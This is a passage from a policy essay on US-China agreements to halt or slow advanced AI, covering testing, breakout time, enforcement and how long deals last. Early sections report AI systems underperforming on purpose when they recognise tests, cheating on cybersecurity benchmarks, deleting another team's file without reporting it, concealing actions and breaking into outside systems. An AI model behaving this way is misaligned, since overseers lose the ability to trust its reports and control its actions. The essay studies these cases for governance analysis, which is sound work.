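Recognising a test can also change what a model does. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) describes eight experiments on 37 models that anyone can download. The researchers found internal signs of test recognition that persisted after they reworded the tests, and they could manipulate those signs by altering the models' internal activity. They warn that safety claims based on tests can mislead unless they specify which kind of test awareness was measured.

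In a 2025 experiment, OpenAI and Apollo Research gave the o3 model a chemistry test and planted a note warning that any model with a high score faced deletion. The model worked out the correct answers and then failed the test on purpose, according to *Evaluation Awareness*, an explainer from the American think tank IAPS. Because the note gave the model a reason to fail, the experiment does not show how often models would do this unprompted. At the end of 2025, AISI knew of models that deliberately underperformed when prompted, but had no evidence of any that did so spontaneously, according to the law firm CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026).

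Tests still provide useful evidence if dangerous models fail them more often than safe ones do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one in ten of the models that developers submit is dangerous, that safe models pass 95 percent of the time, and that the tests catch nine dangerous models out of ten. The chance that a model is dangerous after it has passed is then

(0.1 × 0.1) / (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.95) ≈ 1.2%

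But if dangerous models recognise the tests and pass as often as safe ones, the chance stays at 10 percent however many tests the reviewers run.

A permissive regime would also face this risk repeatedly. If each approval had an independent 1.2 percent chance of letting through a dangerous model, the chance of letting through at least one in 20 approvals would be 21 percent. Real approvals would not be independent, because developers build their models in similar ways. The chance of at least one mistake might therefore be lower, but one wrong assumption could lead reviewers to approve many dangerous models.

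### Models that cheat and exceed their instructions

AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, sometimes cheat by taking a shortcut that satisfies the scoring system without doing the job properly. Gray Swan measures how often they do this in 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one of these scenarios, in which someone asked an agent to free up storage space. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

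The results from December 2026 vary enormously:

| Model | Developer | Share of runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

These differences are encouraging for a permissive regime, because if some developers can build models that cheat in fewer than 1 percent of runs, regulators could reasonably require others to get well below 50 percent. But a model that rarely cheats in Gray Swan's scenarios might cheat more in other settings, and a cheating rate does not measure how a much more capable system would behave if it had a chance to escape control.

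Cheating can also make a model look more capable than it is. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions and checked all 1,518 attempts individually. With ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5 percent of the time but solved the task honestly only 26.1 percent of the time. Some looked up published solutions on the internet, and others read the answers from the computers running the test.

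Kouremetis then told the models not to cheat, and in the strictest version listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. The cheating rate fell from 33 to 8.5 percent, but eight models still passed some tasks by cheating. Four models responded to an instruction not to cheat by cheating more.

Evaluators had earlier missed much of this problem. CAISI, the AI evaluation centre of the US standards agency, built an AI tool to search the records of its past tests for cheating, and found it in only 0.3 percent of the records from the same set of tasks. That percentage includes failed attempts, so it is not directly comparable, but the gap is still very large.

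Agents have also misbehaved outside tests. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by the non-profit METR, lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against a user's intentions. In 25 of them, the agent went beyond its task and tried to conceal something. The catalogue does not show how common such behaviour is, because nobody knows how many incidents went unreported or how many tasks agents completed without trouble. But the cases refute any safety case that assumes an agent will always stay within its instructions.

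Testing an AI for dangerous capabilities can itself be dangerous. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were looking for answers to a cybersecurity test, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news story about Gray Swan's results. In August, AISI reported that agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had taken sustained action against real people. It paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests, tightened the agents' internet access and began monitoring tests as they ran. By October it could resume most of its testing, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). An international regime would need at least as much security, since an American test that damaged Chinese computers could endanger the agreement.

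The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warned in February that models were becoming harder to test reliably before release, because they increasingly recognised tests and exploited loopholes in them. Dangerous abilities could therefore go unnoticed until people were using a model.

### Whose tests would count

In *Stopping AI is easier than Regulating it*, Krueger calls current testing "largely a matter of vibes" and claims that no existing set of tests can rule out a system going rogue. The evidence that AI systems can recognize tests supports this claim, because a system that behaves well only when it suspects it is being tested can pass any number of tests and still go rogue.

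Krueger also expects the United States and China each to favour tests that suit their own systems, and he doubts that combining the two countries' tests would help. Either country could use a demanding test to block a rival's product.

Either government could get a favourable result without cheating openly, through its choice of test questions and conversations. Li and colleagues found that questions chosen because they worked well on one model could work little better than guessing on another. The results also depended on which real conversations were used. Every model they studied rated conversations written by one version of Claude as the least test-like, and using conversations from different models could change how the studied models ranked. Two honest laboratories could therefore easily disagree about which country's model was better at recognising tests.

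Gray Swan's results on cheating by AI models could start a similar argument. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic took the first seven places, while InternetUA reports that open models from the Chinese companies Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst. Chinese officials might reasonably ask whether an American company had written scenarios that suited American models, although national bias is not an obvious explanation for the ranking because two American models, Grok and one of Google's, did even worse.

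Secrecy makes such disputes harder to settle. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private because developers could otherwise train models on them. If the United States did the same, China could not check whether the questions were fair, but sharing them would let Chinese developers prepare for them. A neutral laboratory might hold questions from both countries and publish them after a decision, but it would constantly need new ones. Questions about pathogens or unpatched software flaws would be particularly hard to share because they could help an attacker.

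Both countries already have institutions that could contribute. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) cites safety tests from an institute in Beijing and a risk management framework by Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and Concordia AI. AISI agreed in 2026 to work with Australia and Germany on AI safety, so allies are building shared expertise more quickly than rivals. Anthropic hopes that democracies will set the rules and norms for AI, though it also supports working with China on safety where possible. If American officials took the same view, they would be reluctant to give Chinese reviewers an equal vote.

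Some scientific cooperation already crosses this divide. China nominated an expert to the panel that advised on the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, although the report does not list the United States among the nominating countries. The panel gave only technical feedback and did not endorse any policy. It is much easier for governments to agree that tests are becoming less reliable than to agree to block a company's model, especially when the company expects to earn billions from it.

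Under Plan A, bargaining power would settle disputes such as the one over AI that keeps learning while people use it. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that there is little reason to expect bargaining to produce wise decisions. A country might make a concession on safety in return for one on trade, or oppose a harmless system because a rival would benefit from it.

### Whether strict standards would improve the evidence

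In his reply to Krueger, Ron Bodkin argues that the weakness of testing is a reason to set high standards. A convincing safety case cannot rest on a few tests, he says, because models recognise tests and sometimes underperform on purpose. He also notes that Krueger himself helped write an influential paper on safety cases.

Bodkin's argument depends on incentives. He says AI companies give safety only "scraps", and asks what would happen if half of a laboratory's resources went into building strong safety cases. A company that could not release a model without convincing independent reviewers would have a commercial reason to pay for that work. Bodkin also thinks the United States and China both want AI to be safe and can be persuaded that winning with unsafe AI would not be a victory. Under strict rules, a refusal to approve a project would come with clear evidence of danger, and he thinks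 such evidence is probably the best way to stop it.

Improvements in misuse safeguards give his argument some support. Developers put more effort into defences that outsiders could test, and those defences became much harder to beat. Safety research might speed up in the same way if companies' sales depended on it.

But reviewers could reward the right work only if they could tell a good safety case from a bad one, and they cannot yet do this reliably for the most serious risks. If a thorough case and a merely persuasive one are equally likely to win approval, a company will be tempted to pay for persuasion. It could hire skilled writers, choose favourable tests or train a model until it passed them. Extra spending would then produce longer documents without making the systems safer. Feakins and colleagues report a related criticism from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who fears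 that writing safety cases damages people's judgment and would prefer developers to concentrate on collecting evidence.

Regulators also have far less money than the companies they would supervise. IFP has urged Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year. Chatham House cites an estimate that cloud companies will invest $527 billion in 2026, more than 6,000 times as much. Most of that money pays for buildings and chips, so the comparison exaggerates the gap in expertise. But a regulator on CAISI's scale would still struggle to repeat every important experiment.

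Governments could test their reviewers before relying on them. One team of researchers could secretly train some models to behave dangerously in rare circumstances, and the reviewers would try to pick them out from harmless ones. American and Chinese teams could set these tests for each other. Repeated failure would be a strong reason not to let the reviewers approve more capable systems, though success would not prove that they could catch one with unfamiliar goals.

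Until reviewers can pass trials like these, they could refuse every system they are unsure about. They might often be confident enough to approve ordinary software tools and narrow medical systems. But a strict reviewer would usually have to refuse a general system more capable than any before it, so the regime would in practice halt the development of such systems while leaving the chips in place.

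### The decisions a halt leaves

A halt would still require some of these decisions. Under MIRI's draft, inspectors would review medium-sized training runs and decide whether a specialised system was really specialised. A halt that left existing models in use would also mean accepting their risks without a convincing safety case for each one. Krueger's plan would require the fewest such decisions, because most people could no longer run advanced AI.

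The harder decision comes when governments consider ending a halt, whatever conditions they have set for ending it. A developer would again propose a system more capable than any in use, and the United States and China would again have to agree on whether it was safe. They might have better tests by then, and companies would have had less opportunity to overwhelm reviewers with one new model after another. But researchers could have tried those tests only on today's models, and tests that worked on those might fail on the first much more capable system.

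## What happens if a country breaks the agreement

Breakout time is how long a country needs, after abandoning an agreement, to build the AI that the agreement forbids. The term comes from nuclear arms control, where it usually means the time a country needs to produce enough material for one bomb. Other governments have to notice the violation, decide that it is real and respond before the breakout time runs out. If noticing takes three months and responding takes two, a breakout time of a year leaves seven months to spare, but a breakout time of four months is too short for the response to come in time.

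Breakout time depends mostly on what the agreement leaves in place:

| What the country still has | Likely breakout time | What takes the time |
|---|---|---|
| No advanced chips or chip factories (Krueger's plan) | Years | Rebuilding the chip industry |
| Chips that are idle or run existing models (MIRI's draft, most versions of Plan S) | Months | Training and refining a better model |
| Huge data centres and AI as good as top experts (Plan A in the mid-2030s) | Perhaps weeks or days | Research by the AI |

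Under Krueger's plan, a violator would have to start with the machines that make chips. It would also need the fast memory that AI chips use. Three Korean and American companies dominate the market for that memory, according to the MIRI Technical Governance Team. China is trying to reproduce every part of the supply chain, but progress is slow. A country that started after the factories were gone would probably take longer than China, and other governments would have a good chance of noticing the construction.

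A halt that leaves the chips running gives much less warning. If a government took over a million H100-equivalents on its own territory and ran them at 40 percent of top speed, it could complete a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times the limit in MIRI's draft, in about a month. Preparing the run and refining the model would probably extend the total time to several months, and the model might still fall well short of superintelligence.

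Under Plan A, a country could break out much faster by seizing declared data centres than by running a secret project. Astral Codex Ten reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that a secret project with the 1.5 percent of chips that inspectors had missed would need more than a decade to set off an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in AI capability that occurs when AI systems do the research that improves AI. A government that seized the declared data centres under its control would have far more chips.

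### How fast an intelligence explosion could be

Tom Davidson focuses on this danger in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* (2026). Plan A would stop AI on the brink of an intelligence explosion in about 2030 and then let companies keep building data centres. Davidson compares this to stopping a fire at the gates of a city and then filling the city with wooden buildings.

In the Plan A scenario, the world's compute grows about 100-fold by 2033 and a further 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. If an explosion would have taken a year in 2030, then after k tenfold increases it would take

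365 / 5ᵏ days

That is about 15 days in 2033, when k = 2, and 14 hours in 2040, when k = 4.

The compute growth comes from a scenario, the one-year starting point is an illustration, and the fivefold speed-up is an estimate that nobody has been able to test. The economist Li Gan assumes a weaker effect in *Agreements Have a Clock*, where research speeds up with the square root of compute. Weaker effects give governments more time, but not a great deal:

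| Speed-up from ten times the compute | Duration in 2033 | Duration in 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| 5-fold (AI Futures Project) | 15 days | 14 hours |
| 3.2-fold (Gan) | 5 weeks | 4 days |
| 2-fold (invented) | 3 months | 3 weeks |

A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* objects that some research takes a fixed time however many chips are available. For example, an experiment may need a week to produce a result. If such waiting made up 5 percent of the original year, the explosion would last at least 18 days, even with unlimited compute. This is a good reason to doubt the 14-hour figure, but 18 days is still very little time for two governments to settle a dispute.

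Another commenter doubts that current AI is close to an intelligence explosion, because models learn new skills too slowly. They still consider the growing stock of chips dangerous, because whoever eventually finds a better method could run it on all of them.

How much the extra speed matters also depends on how dangerous a slower explosion would have been. Davidson notes that if a slower explosion was already 99 percent likely to kill everyone, making it 100 times faster could hardly make things worse. But if a shortage of compute would otherwise have prevented an explosion and kept the risk at 10 percent, the extra chips could create a danger that would not have existed without Plan A. His criticism should therefore worry optimists about AI more than it worries MIRI.

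Unused algorithms would accumulate along with the chips. A country that broke the agreement could almost immediately adopt methods that companies had published and governments had banned. As more countries acquired enough compute and knowledge to do this, each would have more reason to fear that another would break the agreement first, and that fear might lead one of them to break it.

### Mutually assured compute destruction

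To guard against a faster race, Plan A requires the new data centres to be destroyed if the deal collapses. The AI Futures Project calls this mutually assured compute destruction.

The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, where China could easily destroy them, and China would put its own in Canada. The chips would stop working unless they kept receiving coded messages from the rival government. If China found that the United States had broken the deal, it would stop sending the messages and destroy the American data centres. Both countries would also keep their chip factories and robots in zones that the other could destroy, so that a violator could not rebuild quickly.

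In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo favours putting data centres in third countries because an attack there could avoid casualties and would be less likely to start a world war than an attack on American or Chinese soil. The host countries might object. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* quotes a critic who cannot imagine Canadian voters accepting thousands of Chinese data centres, especially if China chose Canada because the United States could easily attack it. Mowshowitz thinks this objection would not be especially hard to overcome if Canada earned enough from the data centres.

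Davidson doubts that the arrangement would work fast enough. Inspectors who needed several days to detect an intelligence explosion would use up much of the available time if it took two weeks, and would be too late if it took 14 hours. He says he is no expert on verification, but he expects reliable detection to be very difficult when a violator has millions of expert-level AIs to help it. He wants developers to train AI systems everywhere to refuse to give such help.

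The response could also be slow, especially if the violator had troops near its data centres. Davidson suggests keeping each country's armed forces away from the countries that host its data centres. A third major AI power would make a response harder still. If Europe caught up and placed some of its data centres near the United States and others near China, neither country could stop Europe by itself, so the United States would have to trust China to do its part.

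### Whether a government would carry out the threat

Davidson worries most that the victim of a violation would choose not to retaliate. Under nuclear deterrence, each side holds back because it expects the other to strike back. But under Plan A, if the United States broke the deal, China would have to destroy American data centres even though it knew that the United States would then destroy China's.

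By that stage of the scenario, the data centres, factories and robots make up most of the physical economy. Destroying them would cause an enormous and certain loss to prevent an uncertain danger. Davidson notes that Nvidia successfully lobbied the American government to remove export controls on its chips, and he expects far stronger pressure against destroying most of the economy.

Retaliation would not restore an even race either, because the United States would keep much of what it had learned. Both countries would also still have compute in storage that the other could not reach. Davidson calculates that the American advantage in compute over China in 2040 would be about 2 to 1 before the destruction and 10 to 1 afterwards.

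China would therefore retaliate only if its leaders were very worried about the intelligence explosion. Suppose, with invented numbers, that they value a catastrophe at 0, a world without data centres at 0.5 and surviving a race at 0.8. If p is the chance that the race ends in catastrophe, retaliation is the better choice when

0.5 > (1 − p) × 0.8

This requires p to be above 37.5 percent. Leaders who signed the deal because of a 10 percent risk would let the violation pass, and if Washington expected that, the threat would not deter Washington.

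Plan A leaves this choice to national governments. The essay *What Plan A Cannot Verify* observes that the monitoring works in the AI Futures Project's own accounts of how the plan could fail, but the people responsible explain the warnings away. The essay accepts that destroying compute would leave countries with no net gain from violating the agreement, but Davidson does not.

Davidson's possible remedy is to let highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres without human approval. This would remove the hesitation, but a false alarm could then destroy most of two economies. Governments would also have to trust AI with an extremely dangerous decision while still trying to find out whether they could trust it. Withholding the coded messages would be a safer first step, because the chips could start again if the suspicion proved wrong.

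Kokotajlo partly answers the worry about motives. He told Rodriguez and Cox that AI differs from nuclear weapons because it threatens the country that builds it. A nuclear arsenal is very unlikely to explode by accident, whereas he thinks AI would more likely than not turn against people under current conditions. A president could also use superintelligence to take over the United States, which gives Americans a domestic reason to want the deal. A faster intelligence explosion would be harder to control, so a government that understood this would have even more reason not to start one. But the governments most likely to break the agreement are those that underestimate the danger.

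### Davidson's alternative

Davidson would consider banning new compute and chip factories while letting developers improve software slowly, much as Plan A* would. An intelligence explosion would then have far less compute to use.

Davidson acknowledges a large safety drawback. Developers with plenty of compute can build big models that reason in readable text, but if they have less, they may turn to smaller models that reason in "neuralese", internal numbers that people cannot easily interpret. Software also leaks to secret projects more easily than hardware does. To address this, he suggests better security, methods that work only at large scale, and software that runs badly on secret projects' chips.

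He is not sure which approach is safer, but leans towards starting with software because governments could change course more easily. If software progress proved too dangerous, they could let companies build more data centres. If they began with data centres and then found that they could not reliably destroy them in a crisis, they would have to persuade people to give up a hugely valuable industry.

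This argument is persuasive about hardware, but it leaves out how hard it is to take back an algorithm once it has spread. Starting with software keeps the choice open only if the new methods stay secret or need large data centres.

Davidson also worries that Plan A would strengthen China, which would catch up in compute and algorithms before any renewed race. He thinks a decisive Chinese victory would probably produce a single global dictator. He still thinks the plan's logic is sound, and that the plan would reduce the risk of an AI takeover more than it would increase the risk of Chinese domination.

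### Gan's model of the time left to respond

A country could also answer a violation by restarting its own AI development. *Agreements Have a Clock* examines whether the threat to do so could hold together a 36-month pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind. The leader proposes a level of monitoring, and the follower accepts or refuses. If it accepts, both pay for the monitoring and then decide whether to pause or secretly continue. Gan gives each outcome a value:

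| Outcome for a country | Value before monitoring costs |
|---|---|
| It continues and the other does not respond | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It waits while the other continues | 0.6 |

Without monitoring, each country does better by continuing development, whatever the other does. Both therefore race and get a payoff of 1.0 each, although both would prefer a mutual pause.

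Suppose monitoring reveals a violation at an average rate of m times a month, and the other country has w months in which a response would still help. The chance of discovering the violation in time is 1 − e^(−mw). A violator then ends up in a race worth 1.0, but otherwise it gets 3.2. Complying is at least as good if

2.5 ≥ (1 − e^(−mw)) × 1.0 + e^(−mw) × 3.2

This holds when mw is at least 0.383. Monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27m, and cooperation is worth only 1.5 more than racing, so neither will accept m above 0.056. Cooperation is therefore possible only if w is at least 0.383 / 0.056, or about 6.9 months.

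The longer the pause lasts, the faster a follower that cheats can catch the paused leader, even though neither country's AI improves during the pause. Compute doubles every six months in the model, so a country that starts cheating later has more of it. The follower needs 12 months to catch up if it starts cheating when the pause begins, 8.6 months if it starts after a year and 5.7 months if it starts after two years. Its catch-up time falls below the required 6.9 months in month 18.9 of the pause.

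Gan does not present 18.9 months as an estimate of how long a treaty would last. The values in the table are his choices, and he says no evidence guides the ones for survival and strategic control. Changing other assumptions moves the date considerably:

| Change to the main example | Last month in which cooperation is possible |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never possible |
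| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| The countries are equal and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |
| The countries are equal and a six-month lead is decisive | Never possible |

The main example also assumes that a follower gains a decisive advantage by overtaking the paused leader. If winning instead required being first to build AI better than top human experts, the follower's violation would fail in Gan's simulation. The leader would still reach that level first, in month 39.6, even if it waited for the pause to end before restarting.

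Deterrence in this model provides weak protection. At the minimum level of monitoring, a violation has only a 32 percent chance of being discovered in time. That is enough to deter a government that calculates as the model assumes, but one that cheated anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time. Reducing a cheater's chance of success to 5 percent at the start of the pause would lower each country's payoff by about 6.7, more than four times what it gains from cooperating.

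Gan also finds a version of the problem that worries Davidson. Under the AI Futures Project's estimates of danger, an immediate race is so likely to end in catastrophe that the leader would keep waiting even after a violation, so its threat to race is not believable at first. Safety research makes the threat believable after 6.1 months, and cooperation is then possible only until month 10.4.

Plan A's pause lasts five years, much longer than most of these periods. Compute would grow roughly 1.6-fold a year instead of the fourfold Gan assumes, so the time to respond would shrink more slowly. But if Davidson's calculation is even roughly right, that time would already be very short when the pause began. A halt that also stopped chip production would prevent compute growth from shortening it, although better algorithms still could. Removing chips would lengthen the time to respond.

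### Countries that never join

A country outside the agreement would break no promise by developing superintelligence, but the danger would be the same. The MIRI Technical Governance Team lists several ways that such countries could weaken a halt. Their companies could undercut competitors that have to pay for safety, and researchers could move to these countries to continue forbidden work. Members would have to pay to monitor nonmembers, which might discourage small countries from joining. The team concedes that a halt without worldwide coverage cannot fully eliminate the risk.

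The team proposes a coalition that controls the supply of chips. If the United States, China and their close allies belonged, the team thinks it would be virtually impossible for anyone else to make state-of-the-art AI hardware. Members would refuse to export chips or chipmaking equipment to outsiders, or to let them use members' data centres remotely. Outsiders' existing chips would gradually break down. Countries with large numbers of chips would have to join early for this to work.

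The coalition would offer countries outside it supervised access to its computing power, and technical help if they were poorer. Countries that still refused to join could face sanctions, visa bans and a ban on selling their AI services to members. Members would also forbid their citizens to fund, teach or otherwise assist banned research anywhere in the world, and could arrest researchers who moved abroad to do it.

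The MIRI team cites North Korea and Iran as examples of how such pressure works. Other countries imposed crippling sanctions on North Korea and repeatedly sabotaged Iran's nuclear programme. These cases show that a coalition can make a forbidden programme slow and expensive. But North Korea built the bomb anyway, and a similar failure with superintelligence could be fatal. Control over chips is a better reason to think enforcement could work, at least until algorithms improve enough for a small stock of chips to be dangerous. The team expects a country with little compute to need many years to make those improvements, but says that stopping it gets harder the longer governments wait.

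Plan A offers outsiders more than Krueger's plan does, so fewer countries would have reason to refuse, but it would also spread advanced AI to more countries that might later break the rules. Krueger's plan offers outsiders no AI in return for joining, but once the chip factories were gone, those countries would find it very hard to build AI themselves.

### Enforcement and the risk of war

If sanctions failed, the coalition in MIRI's draft could disrupt a forbidden project with cyber operations, then seize or disable its hardware and, in an extreme case, destroy it. It could use these measures against both members and outsiders. They would probably be feasible against a small country, but an attack on American or Chinese data centres could start a nuclear war. The MIRI Technical Governance Team considers uncontrolled superintelligence even more catastrophic than nuclear war. Leaders who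 were less certain of that would probably hesitate, as Davidson expects them to under Plan A.

Doing without an agreement could also lead to war. In Lawfare's *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2040* (2026), Kokotajlo says that China and Russia might fear that an American company's superintelligence would undermine their governments or assassinate their leaders. A government with that fear might attack before the company finished building it. Some strategists want to use this danger as a deterrent called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which states sabotage any rival that tries to dominate through AI. *To MAIM or Not to MAIM* calls the idea unrealistic and warns that the AI race increases the incentive to strike a competitor's infrastructure first.

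That essay instead proposes making AI systems harder to attack. Better defences would make a surprise attack less tempting, but Plan A depends on data centres that a rival can easily destroy, so it has to rely on each side's fear of losing its own data centres to prevent a first strike. The two sides might not be equally afraid, because the United States would have most of the compute that survived an exchange of attacks. Chinese leaders could suspect Washington of inventing a violation to gain that advantage.

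The danger of such a misunderstanding is greatest when breakout time is short. If a rival needed years to rebuild its chip industry, a government could demand an inspection, wait for the result and try sanctions before considering force. If breakout took only two weeks, the government might have to choose, before anyone could establish whether the alarm was real, between accepting its rival's explanation and destroying the data centres that both economies depended on.

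## How long an agreement would last and what the time would be used for

An agreement can also fail without anyone secretly building a forbidden AI. A new president might withdraw from it, or governments might stop enforcing it. The AI Futures Project's main argument for letting development continue is that if a deal may fail at any time, its members should get as much safety work done as they can in each year it lasts. Plan A says more capable AI could do most of that work.

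Kokotajlo told Axios that delaying superintelligence would give society more time to prepare for it and to solve the problems it raises. However, *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, a post by one of the scenario's authors, argues that a well-run five-year slowdown could reduce the danger more than a ten-year pause at a low level of capability. If researchers had paused AI for years before anyone invented the transformer, they would have studied systems that soon became obsolete, and much of their safety work might have been useless for today's models.

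Eli Lifland, another co-author, compares Plan A and Plan S by asking what each would have achieved if the deal dissolved after three years. Under Plan A, people would have used better AI to do a lot of alignment research and to improve their own decisions. Under Plan S, they would have gained three years compared with an unrestrained race, but got much less useful work from AI. Lifland still considers Plan S a big improvement on every option except Plan A.

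*A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* quotes the scenario's rule for choosing between Plan S and Plan A. Under this rule, Plan S is better if the deal is stable and if more capable AI would either help little with safety or add more danger than it removed. Plan A is better if the deal is unstable and if AI could help a lot with safety without much danger.

### How likely a deal is to fail

Lifland estimates a 35 to 40 percent chance, with wide error bars, that a deal dissolves or becomes badly weakened within five years. He thinks the two outcomes contribute about equally to that figure. Friedman reports that the project's estimate for ten years is roughly 48 percent.

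Together, these numbers imply that most of the danger comes early. The deal has a 60 to 65 percent chance of surviving the first five years and a 52 percent chance of surviving all ten. If it survives the first five, the chance that it fails in the next five is therefore between

1 − 0.52 / 0.60 ≈ 13% and 1 − 0.52 / 0.65 = 20%

The yearly risk of failure falls from about 8 to 10 percent in the first period to about 3 to 4 percent in the second. If it stayed at its initial level, the chance of failure within ten years would be 58 to 64 percent.

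It is plausible that the risk of failure would fall somewhat over time because the weakest deals would fail first, and better technology might also help. According to *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review on LessWrong, AI could do little to enforce the deal at the start but much more later. In the Plan A scenario, reliable lie detection eventually makes international agreements more stable, because a government that planned to cheat would need an excuse for refusing to prove its honesty. Lifland guesses that Plan S would be more likely to fail than Plan A because it would lack such tools, although he thinks AI progress could also be destabilising.

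Other changes would make a deal harder to keep. Compute would keep growing under Plan A, so a country could gain far more by breaking the deal late than early. In Forethought, Davidson also points out that presidents will change and that public support may fade. A deal made in 2029 would have to outlast the American elections of 2032 and 2036 to reach 2040, when Xi Jinping would be 87. In Gan's model, too, a pause becomes harder to sustain as compute grows, so the risk of failure could rise over time.

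The estimates of 35 to 40 percent and 48 percent are judgments by a small team, and they apparently draw on the same analysis. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* rounds the ten-year estimate to 50 percent, but this isn't independent support. Given Lifland's error bars, the apparent fall in risk after five years could just reflect rounding and guesswork.

Washington and Moscow kept several of their most important arms agreements for well over ten years, so a 48 percent chance of failure looks rather high, though the sample is small. Astral Codex Ten cites START and New START, which together lasted a few decades, and the nuclear agreement with Iran, which the United States left within three years. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty lasted 30 years, and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which banned a class of missiles, lasted a little longer.

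However, those treaties covered weapons that both sides already had in large numbers, so neither gave up much by waiting another year. Countries would give up more by keeping an AI agreement if the forbidden technology became more valuable. The agreement could also fail for reasons unrelated to AI. Russia suspended New START during the war in Ukraine, and a crisis over Taiwan could end an AI deal that the United States and China had both kept.

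Governments have also become less willing to make agreements of this kind. Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026), in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, examined 128 arms control agreements concluded between 1817 and 2021 and found that almost 40 percent had no oversight. Governments made 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s. Wan and colleagues think that verified agreements require rivals to trust each other at a time when both feel very vulnerable, and that those conditions ended when post-Soviet optimism collapsed. The study counts how often governments make verified agreements, not how long they keep them. But if the mistrust that prevents new agreements also weakens old ones, we should expect a new agreement to last less long than the Cold War treaties did.

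The estimates are especially discouraging for a long halt like the one Scher and colleagues propose, which would last decades if necessary. If a halt had the same 52 percent chance of getting through its first ten years without dissolving or becoming badly weakened, and then a 3 to 4 percent risk of either in each later year, its chance of reaching 30 years intact would be only about one in four.

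A failed halt would be less dangerous if governments had first removed the chips. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, a commenter estimated that rebuilding the supply chain and training advanced AI again would take 10 to 20 years, which would give governments time to revive the agreement. Someone replied that this would be better than nothing, but that a deal would bring much less benefit if people didn't use better AI to do useful work while it lasted.

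The commenter answered that the world might become safer by itself in the meantime. In a hundred years, the great powers might be as friendly as France and Germany became over the past century, as Europe moved towards democracy and peace. But that century also included the Second World War, so even if relations between the great powers eventually improved, there could be a major war first.

### What AI would do for safety research

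*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* suggests that avoiding the worst outcomes might require hundreds or thousands of years of alignment research at human speed. No agreement is likely to last that long, so the paper favors having large numbers of fast, capable AI systems do the research.

Astral Codex Ten describes how this could begin before anyone knew whether the systems were trustworthy. Companies would keep them in guarded data centres, where AI from other companies and countries would watch them and alert people to anything suspicious. Researchers would also deliberately create some misaligned systems under tight control and study their behaviour. The ordinary systems would first help develop AI that people could trust to do alignment research without faking the results. People would then hand over far more of the work, possibly tens of billions of researcher-years.

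At best, this research would replace today's AI with a more mathematical kind whose good behaviour people could prove. The first steps are the most delicate, because researchers would have to check work done by AI systems that might be trying to mislead them.

Even if AI did none of the research, more advanced systems might be useful to study. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* made an earlier version of this argument. It suggested timing a short pause just before AI became dangerous, because alignment research works better when researchers can experiment on more advanced models. Davidson accepts that extra compute could also help, because developers would have enough for models whose reasoning people can read.

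How well AI could do the research itself is less certain. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that AI's inefficient use of data is the strongest remaining candidate for a barrier to its progress, but that this matters less in AI research, because people can generate huge amounts of data for it. Researchers can do this for a training method by trying it out and scoring it thousands of times. But they can't safely generate thousands of examples to answer the most important question in alignment, which is whether a system much more capable than any before it would stay under control.

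Some alignment work would suit AI better, such as writing mathematical proofs, which a program can check. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) describes a plan to extract the algorithms inside a trained model and prove that they meet safety requirements. If this worked, people could rely on the proof without trusting the AI that found it. They would still have to state correctly what the verified system must never do. Finke also notes that many AI developers consider provably safe systems out of reach.

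How much AI could help depends mainly on the share of the work it could not speed up. Plan A reaches expert-level AI after about five years, which leaves another five for that AI to do alignment research. Suppose it could do 80 percent of the work a hundred times faster and did nothing to speed up the rest. The overall gain would be

1 / (0.2 + 0.8 / 100) ≈ 4.8

Five years would then yield about 24 years of progress at human speed. If AI could speed up 99 percent of the work, research would go about 50 times faster overall, and five years would yield about 250 years of progress. Only the second figure is close to the hundreds of years that Plan A says people may need. Plan A therefore depends on AI doing nearly all of the research, including the parts where good work is hardest to recognise.

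### The case for staying further away

One of the critics of Lifland's comparison argued on LessWrong that the tasks AI does well, or will soon do well, are not the bottleneck in alignment research. On this view, AI could produce enormous numbers of experiments and papers without bringing researchers much closer to solving alignment.

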